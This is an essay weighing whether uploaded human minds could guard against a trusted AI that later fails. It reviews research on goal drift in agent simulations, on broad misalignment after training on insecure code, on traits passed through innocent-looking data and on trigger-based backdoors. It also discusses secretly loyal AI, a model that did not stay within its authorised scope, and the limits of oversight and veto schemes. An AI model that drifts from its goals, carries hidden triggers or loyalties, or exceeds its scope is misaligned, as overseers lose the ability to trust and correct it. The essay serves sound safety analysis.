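# Uploaded humans as a hedge against the failure of an aligned AI

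## What the proposal is and who has made it

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An uploaded human is a person, or a copy of a person, running as such a model. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Uploading is best known as a way to escape death, but it also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. One such argument is that people who have come to depend on a very capable AI could continue to rely on it while keeping some uploaded humans able to detect its failure, resist it or replace it. This report calls that arrangement "the hedge". No author seems to have worked it out at length, but parts of it appear in writing on related questions.

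Suppose an AI runs the power grids, research laboratories and air defences of several countries. Its developers and users believe it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend or would endorse, and for ten years they see no evidence otherwise. Then one night it starts diverting electricity to laboratories that are making something nobody ordered. An engineer notices after forty minutes. It takes another three hours to wake the people with authority to intervene and convince them that the readings are real. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person (an illustrative figure), it has had the equivalent of five months to prepare for whatever they decide.

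Uploaded humans are interesting here because they could run faster than normal and could be copied. At a speed-up of a thousand, an uploaded human would experience a thousand hours for each hour on the clock. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes both properties. Anyone with the file could duplicate an uploaded human like other software, so one trained engineer could become a thousand. A copy could run fast for the length of a task and then retire at a slow speed. Whoever controls the computer could also return a whole community of such people to an earlier saved state. Karnofsky's companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, addresses how a person inside a computer could do anything outside it. A virtual office with a screen and keyboard would be enough for most remote work, and a robot body could do physical work.

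In the same FAQ, Karnofsky divides the engineering into four parts: observing and characterising what matters in a working brain, writing software that simulates it, running the software, and supplying a good enough virtual body and surroundings. He considers the first part the hard one, and guesses that today's hardware might already be able to run the software. He has no forecast for the neuroscience, but he thinks uploaded humans could arrive within decades because something else, mainly advanced AI, could speed up research of every kind. If that is right, the AI would come first. There would then already be an AI worth hedging against when uploaded humans arrived, though it would probably have helped to build them.

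### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for the hedge runs as follows.

1. People can be wrong in believing that an AI is aligned, or can be right at first and wrong later.
2. If the AI fails, unassisted biological humans will be too slow to respond.
3. Agents of human origin would carry human values.
4. Therefore people should keep some agents of human origin capable of responding at the AI's speed.

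Premise 1 depends on how an AI that earned trust without deception could fail years later. Its goals might change, it might make a terrible mistake while its goals stay the same, or someone might take control of it. A safeguard that helps in one of these cases may be useless in another.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the job. An ordinary person can open a circuit breaker in a second, but finding the bad instructions among ten thousand from a normally reliable system takes much longer, and so does running the grid once the system is off. The premise also supports the proposal only if uploaded humans could work at machine speed, which is a separate question about computing and brains.

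People tend to accept premise 3 without much thought, but the argument probably depends on it more than it should. Human values include ambition and loyalty to one's own side. A person who has spent centuries of subjective time inside a computer may also no longer hold the values they had when they were scanned. Uploaded humans would therefore have to stay trustworthy, not just start out that way.

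Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on four other conditions. The uploaded humans would have to survive whatever disabled or corrupted the AI, which is doubtful if both run on the same chips in the same buildings. They would have to be less dangerous than the failure they guard against, but a force that could remove the AI that runs the world could presumably take its place. Somebody would have to set limits that the uploaded humans could accept, since they would be people with a claim to fair treatment. Finally, the arrangement would have to work better than cheaper safeguards.

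### Where the pieces come from

The neuroscientist Randal Koene made an early case that humans need to become competitive with AI. *Embracing competitive developments*, his abstract for a book on the technological singularity, argues from natural selection that because competition goes on everywhere and at every scale, the minds that last will be those that can adapt to many environments. Human minds evolved under pressure to pass on genes in one biosphere. Koene wanted to free them from dependence on that biosphere by moving their functions to other hardware, and he considered brain emulation the most conservative route because it re-implements what the brain already does.

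When he published the argument as a chapter in 2012, he added a direct attack on the plan to build a "friendly" superintelligence. He thought the global cooperation it required was unrealistic and the goal itself was incoherent, because an AI general enough to be useful must learn and change, and so cannot have a permanently fixed set of friendly goals. He preferred a balance of intelligence like the one that already exists among humans, where no one is so far ahead of the others that they depend on that person's goodwill.

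That is a strong form of the claim that alignment can lapse. But Koene used it to argue against relying on a friendly AI at all, so his proposal includes no trusted AI for uploaded humans to watch over. His reasoning also applies to the uploaded humans. He hoped that emulation would let people modify their own minds, including their reward functions, and he warned in the abstract that most modifications could endanger survival. If plasticity rules out permanent friendliness in a machine, it seems to rule it out in an uploaded person who can change their own motives.

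Karnofsky supplies most of the concepts behind the hedge but does not propose it. He writes about how far digital people would transform the world, and he was as worried by them as hopeful about them. In Cold Takes, he predicts that their numbers and speed would make them the dominant political and military players, who would probably determine what life was like for biological humans. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as a modest reserve force. He also raises the possibility of lock-in, in which whoever sets up a virtual environment could keep lasting control over the people inside it. That is a problem too, because the obvious candidate for running the servers is the trusted AI, whose failure the hedge is meant to guard against.

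Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has come closest to making this proposal, though he presented its two halves in separate essays. In a long essay on technology in late 2023, he argued that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of humans using tools with their hands will be able to compete with it. He proposed merging people with computers, first through brain-computer interfaces and eventually through uploading. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described this as a natural progression from keyboard-and-mouse tools to people "merging with them and uploading ourselves". The host, Rob Wiblin, said he suspected that merging was a vain hope.

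In 2023, Buterin wanted uploading to keep humans in charge of their future so that they would not end up as pets. He did not want uploads to serve as guards, and he did not assume there would be an aligned AI for them to watch. In the interview, he also gave a reason to doubt that any balance between powerful agents would last. The ratio between AIs stays fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. For example, two rivals with illustrative capabilities of 10 and 9 stay at that ratio if each grows in proportion to its capability. If each instead grows in proportion to the square of its capability, the second has reached only 47 when the leader reaches 100. Buterin was talking about rival AIs, but uploaded humans who began level with the AI and improved a little more slowly would also fall further and further behind.

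The other half came two years later, in Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which the outcome depends on whether the leading AI is benevolent. In the bad ending, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the AI enormous powers but barely improves everyone else's defences, even though it expects mind uploading and cures for ageing by 2029. He also questioned the common plan of building one dominant AI, making sure it is aligned and helping it win. He argued that this plan may well reduce safety, because it removes the countermeasures people would need if the dominant AI became misaligned.

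This is almost the same reasoning as the hedge, applied to different technologies. The countermeasures Buterin had in mind were air filtering, rapid detection of new viruses, software and hardware that people can verify, and AI that runs locally and is loyal to its user. He includes uploading in a list he introduces as "full science fiction", as a way to survive a plague by replacing the body with a robot and keeping a backup on Mars. In that passage, he presents uploaded people as harder to kill but doesn't discuss whether they could think fast enough to fight back.

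He also stated the assumptions behind his defences. At least some of the people or machines in charge of physical security must be outside the leading AI's control. That AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. A reserve of uploaded humans would depend on the same conditions, and hacking is a worse risk for them than for a filter or a lamp because their own minds could be hacked.

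Buterin's later comments haven't connected uploading with the failure of an aligned AI. In 2026 he still described uploading, or merging with AI, as an option for people who want to keep up with silicon minds that think a million times faster. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a podcast by Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems. Those risks are relevant here because a population that has stopped thinking for itself will be even slower to respond if the AI fails.

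The boldest recent claim comes from Eon Systems, a small San Francisco firm that works on brain emulation. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), which announced the firm's simulated fruit fly, claims that a good human upload would be aligned and could run faster than real time and "keep up with AI". Andregg contrasts this with what he calls the default path, in which a few laboratories build opaque systems and everyone else hopes for the best. The firm has an obvious interest in people believing him, and the post ends by inviting readers to help build the technology. His evidence on speed is that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but comparing components is weak evidence of how fast a whole emulated mind would run.

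The word "aligned" also changes meaning in that post, where Andregg uses it to mean that an upload of you would have your values, memories and moral intuitions. Perhaps it would, but an upload of a tyrant would be aligned in this sense too. The hedge needs people who will act for everybody else when the AI has stopped doing so, and faithful copying provides them only if somebody has chosen well whom to copy.

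### Uploading before advanced AI

Most writing on uploading and AI safety concerns a different and older plan, in which uploaded humans come before superintelligent AI and help to make it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this plan in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of his discussion for an online reading group, distinguishes two transitions, first the arrival of emulations and then AI overtaking them. According to the summary, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its overall effect is unclear once the second is included. The plan looks better to someone who doubts that ordinary humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and worse to someone who fears that brain research will produce brain-like AI before it produces a faithful copy of a person.

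The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the clearest recent version of the plan, which he calls "enhanced human labor". He pictures each AI developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Research that widens the range, better evaluation of risk, and the restraint to stop when necessary all help. These all take thinking, and uploaded humans could do a great deal of it quickly. Carlsmith reports that the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, favours a global halt to frontier development first, and then enhancing humans, who would work out alignment. The halt matters because brain emulation might take a long time.

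Carlsmith counts an emulation as human labour only if it is accurate enough to preserve human motivations and keeps them over time. Otherwise it is another AI whose motivations are uncertain. He suggests that people are tolerably safe largely because society limits what any one of them can do, and that history has few examples of people turning down a chance at absolute power that was likely to succeed. He therefore does not assume that enhanced human labour would be safe if it had the same opportunities to take over as an advanced AI.

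This doubt applies more strongly to the hedge than to the plan he was discussing. An uploaded researcher can study alignment on an isolated machine, hand over the results and stop, but an uploaded guard must have access to grids and weapons, or be able to get it quickly, for as long as the AI is in charge. So an argument that uploaded humans would make good alignment researchers only partly supports the hedge, and it would be wrong to count Carlsmith, Bostrom or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the hedge's advocates.

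One online essay from 2023 falls between the two plans. *We have to Upgrade* allows that people might align a very capable AI "for a little bit" but expects the alignment to be unstable, and concludes that humans must become superintelligent themselves. It estimates that the necessary upgrade is about fifteen years away and loss of control about six, with wide error bars on both, so by its own estimates the upgrade would come too late. The hedge allows more time, because the uploaded humans would have to be ready before the trusted AI failed, not before it was built. A commenter on the essay suggested a similar sequence. The commenter thought brain interfaces would let people keep pace with AI for a few weeks or months at most, but saw brain emulation as promising to attempt with the help of early advanced AI, because more computing hardware could speed emulations up and multiply them. The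 commenter hoped the emulations could then grow by stages into superintelligent minds of human descent, a much larger role than serving as a reserve.

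## How an AI believed to be aligned could fail later

Suppose again that the AI running the power grids starts sending electricity to laboratories that are making something nobody ordered. One explanation is drift, a gradual change in the AI's goals. Over ten years, it might have come to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Another is error, a harmful act or omission by an AI whose goals haven't changed. It might have mistaken a harmless virus for the start of a pandemic and be rushing out a vaccine. The remaining explanation is subversion, which means that somebody has deliberately altered the AI or taken control of it. The laboratories would then be working for that person.

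The engineer's readings would look much the same in all three cases. They would also look the same if the AI had never been aligned and had behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop. A hedge would be useful in that case too, but it is harder to show that an AI that deserved people's trust could later stop deserving it.

### Drift

Most current AI agents are language models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Their operator states the goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text the model reads. At each step the model also reads the record of what it has done so far. The agent can drift from its goal even if nobody changes the model. Language models tend to continue patterns, so one small departure from the goal can make the next more likely, and the instructions make up a smaller share of the text as the record grows.

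Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured the effect by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to instruct each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers compared how much of its budget each model put into the right stocks with and without this pressure, which gave a drift score between 0 and 1. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every model, and the best performer kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

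Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same simulation. They scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it and T is the total budget. A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models stayed at zero for thirty steps. If the researchers had stopped there, drift would have looked like a problem that better models had outgrown.

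They then let GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, run the fund for thirty steps, during which it drifted from its goal, and gave its record to the newer models to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

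The best idea of how this might look from outside comes from a variant of the experiment in which the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through. GPT-4o-mini again ran the fund first. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Somebody checking their latest trades would have thought they had the right goal, because the drift showed in the stocks they kept. An AI that had run a country's infrastructure for ten years would have inherited a great deal, probably including the decisions of earlier, weaker AIs.

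Menon and colleagues tried to identify models prone to drift with a simple test. They gave each model a user message that flatly contradicted its system prompt and checked which it obeyed, but the results correlated poorly with drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its system prompt yet readily inherited drift, while the Gemini models followed the user but coped well when the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt itself.

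The setting also matters a lot. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ordered a queue of patients in an emergency department. GPT-5 mini, which was steady in the investment fund, did worse as a coding agent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke the rules in their system prompts when pressured by appeals to a safety-related value such as privacy or security, and that GPT-5 mini moved furthest in that direction. Such drift could be hard to object to, because an observer who shared the value might take it for good judgement.

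Developers also keep training an AI on new examples after building it, to make it better at particular jobs. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same set of numerical weights, so adjusting them for one job can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to give alarming answers to ordinary questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about half with the more capable GPT-4.1.

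Control models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters, and not just their content. An operator could retrain the trusted AI for one job, check that it now did the job, and miss a change in how it behaved elsewhere. In this experiment a few open-ended questions were enough to reveal the change, though a subtler one might be harder to find. Betley and colleagues also cite later work in which a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the change.

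An AI that people had trusted for years would probably also help to build its replacement. Developers already train models to imitate the output of other models, a method called distillation. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a copy of GPT-4.1, already misaligned from training on insecure code, wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the new model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, an order of magnitude more than in the controls. In another version, the misaligned model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that hinted at misalignment. The new model's rate of misaligned answers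 was still about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a "teacher" model and a "student" model start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, its weights never move against the teacher's change and almost always move partly in the same direction. This means a list of numbers can pass on a trait that has nothing to do with numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, which makes it more a danger among related models than for AI in general. An inspector who read the training data would find nothing wrong with it, so Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations should examine where models and their data came from.

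### Error

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans build bridges for the colonies and spear any anteater that comes near, with little regard for their own safety. Then many of the ants start to die. The humans have never studied infectious disease, because their alignment covers only tasks that the ants can understand. They go on helping the ants that remain, and the colonies collapse. This doesn't trouble the humans much, since they are still doing their tasks well.

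The humans' goals hadn't changed, and nobody had interfered with them. The humans failed because the ants could define good service only in terms of things they had concepts for, and the threat wasn't one of them. By any measure the ants could have applied, the humans' work was excellent to the end. People relying on a trusted AI could be in the same position, seeing good results on everything they had thought to measure while a disaster developed that none of their measures covered.

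The natural response is to give the humans more freedom, and Conitzer considers several ways to do this. In one, they can act on their own ideas but still get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, they can study disease but may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where the predators are but can't explain a fungus to them. Humans who try to work out what the ants would want if they understood more end up with a council that decides, amid controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. The ants lose control over what happens to them if they allow actions they can't understand, but forbidding those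 actions also rules out the cure.

This is a thought experiment, and Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every form of alignment. It also assumes an AI as far above people as people are above ants. He also considers less advanced systems, such as an AI that is far faster than people or better at engineering but understands the world less well in other ways. He thinks such a system might do something disastrous by accident.

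Conitzer sets brain emulation aside, so his chapter leaves open whether uploaded humans would help. Speed alone probably wouldn't be enough, since an ant that thought a thousand times faster would still not understand what a fungus is. Uploaded humans might catch an error that people could understand given enough time, such as one false assumption in ten thousand pages of plans. If the error involved concepts beyond any human mind, they might understand it no better than anyone else.

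Present systems make cruder errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work over long periods, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear link to whether the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was filling up. Unlike the failure in Conitzer's story, a meltdown would be obvious to anyone watching the accounts, but they might not see it coming because performance in these tests didn't decline smoothly beforehand. Years of good service may therefore be weaker evidence about the next year than people would assume.

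### Subversion

Somebody could turn the trusted AI to their own ends without using force, either by tampering with the examples it learns from (data poisoning) or by misusing a job training it. The attacker arranges for the model to learn a certain behaviour in response to a particular signal. The model acts normally in tests because the testers don't know the signal, and acts differently once the signal appears.

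Betley and colleagues produced models of this kind by training them on narrow examples. The models gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. They also warn that their results could make poisoning harder to spot. A developer might screen training data for the harm they are worried about, but a model can learn a much broader range of bad behaviour than its examples contain. Cloud and colleagues suggest that someone could also insert a trait through data that looks innocent, including text that developers collect from the web, though their experiments suggest that the attacker would generally need a model closely related to the target.

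Writers on AI governance say an AI has a "secret loyalty" if it covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to serve everybody. The experiments above don't demonstrate anything this sophisticated. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour they found as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas a secretly loyal AI would have to pursue its patron's interests consistently, even in circumstances nobody had planned for. The patron might also be an executive or a head of government entitled to instruct the AI, which would make the loyalty hard to distinguish from ordinary obedience.

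Of the three failures, subversion could be the hardest for an outside observer to detect in advance. The AI would appear aligned in every situation anyone had examined until someone used the trigger or called on the loyalty.

### What present systems can tell us

Developers sometimes change their minds about a system they were about to trust. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. It is encouraging that the tests found the problem before the public depended on the model, but this also makes the case only loosely comparable to the one the hedge is for. OpenAI could delay the release and accept some lost revenue and embarrassment, but a government whose hospitals and power stations already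 ran on the model couldn't simply withdraw it.

The experiments on present models are an uncertain guide to an AI that could run much of the world, partly because they don't show a single trend. Ordinary pressure caused a lot of drift in the 2025 experiment and almost none in the 2026 one, so greater capability may help. Yet Betley and colleagues found that broad misbehaviour after narrow training was nearly absent in weaker models and most common in the strongest one they tested. Developers have also since replaced most of these models with better ones.

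The tests are artificial. The investment fund offered a choice between two clear goals, and most of the training data in the misalignment studies came from other models. Menon and colleagues also found transcripts in which a model appeared to detect that it was being evaluated. A far more capable AI would presumably be better at telling tests from real use, so its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of alignment. Conitzer argues more broadly that the approaches to alignment concrete enough for informative experiments today are less likely to apply to superintelligence. Cloud's theorem is a partial exception because it covers neural networks in general, but it assumes small training steps and matching starting weights, and the builders of a future AI might use neither.

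### Could an AI's goals be made permanent?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a strong reason to doubt that a trusted AI's goals would drift at all. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and have AI-run institutions pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation interprets the founding documents differently, but a computer can keep an exact copy of the founders' instructions, and potentially of the AI that first carried them out.

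Digital error correction makes the storage part of this very plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that operators keep a trillion-bit record of the AI's goals in eleven places, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year they compare the copies and reset every bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least six copies of the same bit flip in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, so the chance is about 462 × 10⁻³⁶ per bit per year. Across a trillion bits and a trillion years, the chance of even one surviving error is still less than one in a billion.

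A present-day neural network stores whatever goals it has in the same weights as its skills, so learning anything new might change its goals. But operators could save a copy of the whole system and let other copies learn and work for a while. The saved copy could then check what the experienced ones proposed to do, and operators could replace any that had strayed from the original goals. The saved copy could also check a successor before the successor took over. This directly answers Koene's objection to permanently friendly goals, because the copy that judges doesn't have to be the one that learns.

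I don't think the answer settles the matter, because the unaltered copy might not understand what the others had discovered.

If the check vetoed everything it couldn't follow, the AI would stop improving, and if it approved such things, it would be a weak check. Also, if the AI's goal is to do what people want, storing that goal perfectly won't keep the AI's conduct steady, because what people want changes, partly under the AI's influence.

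If the scheme worked anyway, it would prevent random corruption and most of the drift that comes from long operation, retraining and the design of successors. Advocates of the hedge would then have to base their case on error and subversion. The risk of error would be unchanged. The humans in Conitzer's story, for example, could have stayed devoted to the ants for a trillion years and still let the colonies die. Storing the original goals perfectly would also preserve any flaw in them, and might make the flaw harder to correct.

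The scheme would only partly protect against subversion. Comparing the copies would reveal an attack that altered up to five of the eleven. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and someone with authority over all of them could change them all at once. Comparison also wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty planted before the operators saved the first copy, because every copy would contain it and the error correction would preserve it.

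## What uploaded humans would have to do if it failed

If the AI running the grids starts diverting electricity to unexplained laboratories, somebody has to notice. Somebody may then have to block the order, keep the hospitals supplied if the AI stops running the grid, and shut down the laboratories if the AI refuses to. Uploaded humans could do any one of these jobs without the others, and the jobs require very different amounts of power.

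| Job | Information | Authority | Resources | Time to respond | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Records of what the AI did and why, plus readings that don't come from the AI | To inspect anything and publish the findings | Many people with different expertise | Months for drift, hours for subversion | Drift, and errors that people can understand |
| Veto holder | Each major plan before the AI acts on it, with a forecast of the effects | To refuse a plan | Some way to make the refusal binding | As long as the AI can safely wait | Errors the AI is about to make |
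| Operator | How each essential service works today | To run those services without the AI | Controls, staff or robots, spare parts, regular practice | Seconds for a grid, days for food | All three failures, once somebody has detected them |
| Opposing force | Where the AI runs and what it controls | To disable machines and overrule people acting for the AI | Its own computers, power supply and weapons | About as fast as the AI can react | Subversion, and drift so advanced that the AI ignores orders |

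An auditor with no power over the AI could still do a lot of good if people listened. The difficulty is the amount of reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or outside that person's expertise. Uploaded auditors who ran faster might keep up with the pace, but an uploaded electrical engineer would still lack the expertise to review work in virology.

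Auditors could divide the work by subject. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) assumes that no single expert can check all of a superhuman piece of work, and uses specialists who can only say which answers are wrong. Similarly, an uploaded virologist who didn't know what the laboratories were making might still be able to say that it wasn't a vaccine. Two specialists could still miss a fault that lay between their fields.

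Auditors would also need old records, because an AI's drift may be visible only in what it has kept from earlier years, as it was in Menon and colleagues' investment fund. Even complete records might not reveal a secret loyalty.

The operator would be useful whether the AI had drifted, made a mistake or been taken over by someone, because a hospital needs power in every case. But the job would be demanding. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so a crew would need working controls and up-to-date knowledge from the moment it took over. A crew restarted from ten-year-old checkpoints (saved states of uploaded humans) would know how to run the grid only as it was ten years earlier. If the AI had spent those years redesigning the grid around its own abilities, even a well-practised crew might manage to supply only hospitals, water and heating. Even that could make the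 other jobs worthwhile, because stopping the AI would become a realistic option.

An opposing force matters only if the AI, or whoever controls it, won't stop when told to. An AI that had made an honest mistake presumably would stop, unless it was mistaken about the danger of stopping and believed, for example, that millions would die if its vaccine was late. A person who had captured the AI would have no reason to respect a veto. The force might be the only one of the four that worked against that person. But it is also the most dangerous to create, and the AI might react to it long before anything had gone wrong.

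### The last judge

The idea of giving one person a veto over a very powerful AI dates back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. He accepted that such an AI might work as designed and still do harm. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the programmers irrevocably started the AI. The judge would answer only yes or no, and the AI could start only if the answer was yes.

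The power is so narrow because Yudkowsky thought that the programmers had no more right than anyone else to choose humanity's future. A judge who could ask for changes would be choosing it, so he allowed only an off switch. He also saw that people can steer the outcome with an off switch if they use it often enough. If the judge rejects one design, the programmers may try another, and picking one of *n* designs gives them log₂ *n* bits of influence over the future. He suggested at least three tries, which comes to about 1.6 bits, and thought that a team that needed more was incompetent. Sixteen tries would give them four bits. By the same measure, someone with a standing veto who ruled on a thousand of the AI's plans in a year could exert up to a thousand bits of influence, and would in effect be helping to govern.

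The judge could also be wrong. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thought that even most abolitionists, glad to see slavery gone, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today, and he doubted that he could correctly answer ten of the moral questions a judge might face.

In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes in more detail what the reviewer would see. The developers would first build an "oracle", a separate AI built only to answer questions about what the main AI would do. It could provide pictures of the future, figures for the best, worst and average levels of well-being, and biographies of randomly selected people. It could also point out things the reviewer hadn't thought to ask about. The reviewer would then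 have a simple veto, which could be used only a few times before the developers abandoned the project.

Bostrom wanted this review mainly to prevent a catastrophic error. He thought the future held enough resources for an imperfect plan to turn out very well, so the reviewer had no need to adjust the details. He considered the review prudent on balance, though he saw two risks in it. Rival factions that would have accepted an impartial process might start fighting once they could see who would lose, and people might reject a future because it didn't suit their present tastes.

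In both versions, the AI's builders already have reason to trust it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page Yudkowsky edits with others, describes his proposal as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align it on complicated targets. In that respect the last judge is a close precursor of the hedge. The main difference is that the last judge acts once, before launch, when a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before. Uploaded humans would be refusing an AI that people had depended on for years, and a refusal might itself put lives at risk.

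A veto also can't stop an omission. When disease killed the ants in Conitzer's story, a veto holder among them would have had no proposal to veto. Drift could also get past a veto if it happened in many small steps that each looked reasonable.

The designers would also have to decide whether the AI may act when the uploads don't respond. The last judge has to say yes, so the AI can't launch if the judge is missing. That is acceptable, but if an AI already running a power grid needed the same approval, a crash of the uploads' server could cut off the power. If the AI could act without a response, anyone who wanted to bypass the veto would only have to disable the uploads.

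*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a later version in which the switch belongs to a computed, idealised model of a person. In one example, the procedure tries to model a man called Steve but slightly misses, producing a mind that knows it isn't based on a human. That mind is so uncomfortable overruling humans that it approves an AI it considers bad. An uploaded human is meant to be an unidealised copy, so the example applies only loosely. But a copy that doubted it was fully human might defer to biological people, or to the AI they had chosen, when it most needed to overrule them.

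### Judging a more capable system

Suppose the auditors ask about the laboratories, and the AI replies that it has found a dangerous virus that no hospital has yet reported and is making a vaccine. The auditors would have to work out whether this was true, a mistake or a lie. If the AI understands more than people do, some of its best decisions will be just as hard to verify.

Yudkowsky designed a scale to describe what people would want if they knew more, and it is useful here too. You would readily accept a short-distance conclusion once somebody explained it. A medium-distance conclusion would seem obvious after a long education and a lot of argument. A long-distance conclusion would be incomprehensible to you. Uploaded humans who ran fast enough could fit the education and the argument into an hour or so of clock time, which is probably the best reason to want them as judges. More time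 would not help them with long-distance conclusions.

He also suggested that people should demand far more evidence before trusting an incomprehensible "do this" than an incomprehensible "don't do that". Judges could follow this rule by accepting the AI's unexplained warnings and refusing its unexplained projects, but they would then also refuse a vaccine that worked if the AI hadn't explained it.

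Any explanation the uploaded humans received would probably come from the AI itself or through tools it had built. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge questions a single adviser who is told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with one adviser than with two who argued for opposite answers. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An auditor who could question only the trusted AI would be in the same position as a judge with one adviser, and there might be no other AI capable enough to argue the opposite case.

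Even an honest AI adviser might not help. *Superintelligence 25*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that an AI that has failed to learn some subtle human value is unlikely to know which parts of the future to show the reviewer. A preview would therefore probably miss the error. The same post also questions whether human oversight could do much in a world of trillions of AI agents, each smarter and faster than a person. Uploaded humans might make up some of the difference in numbers and speed, but they would still be less intelligent than the AIs they were judging.

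A judge can be less intelligent than the system it judges, but how much less seems to depend on the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weaker language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the effect of this gap using Elo scores, the rating system from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from eleven games. When overseers were 400 points below the system in general ability, their modelled chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game. It was 13.5% in the party game Mafia, where players hide their identities, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

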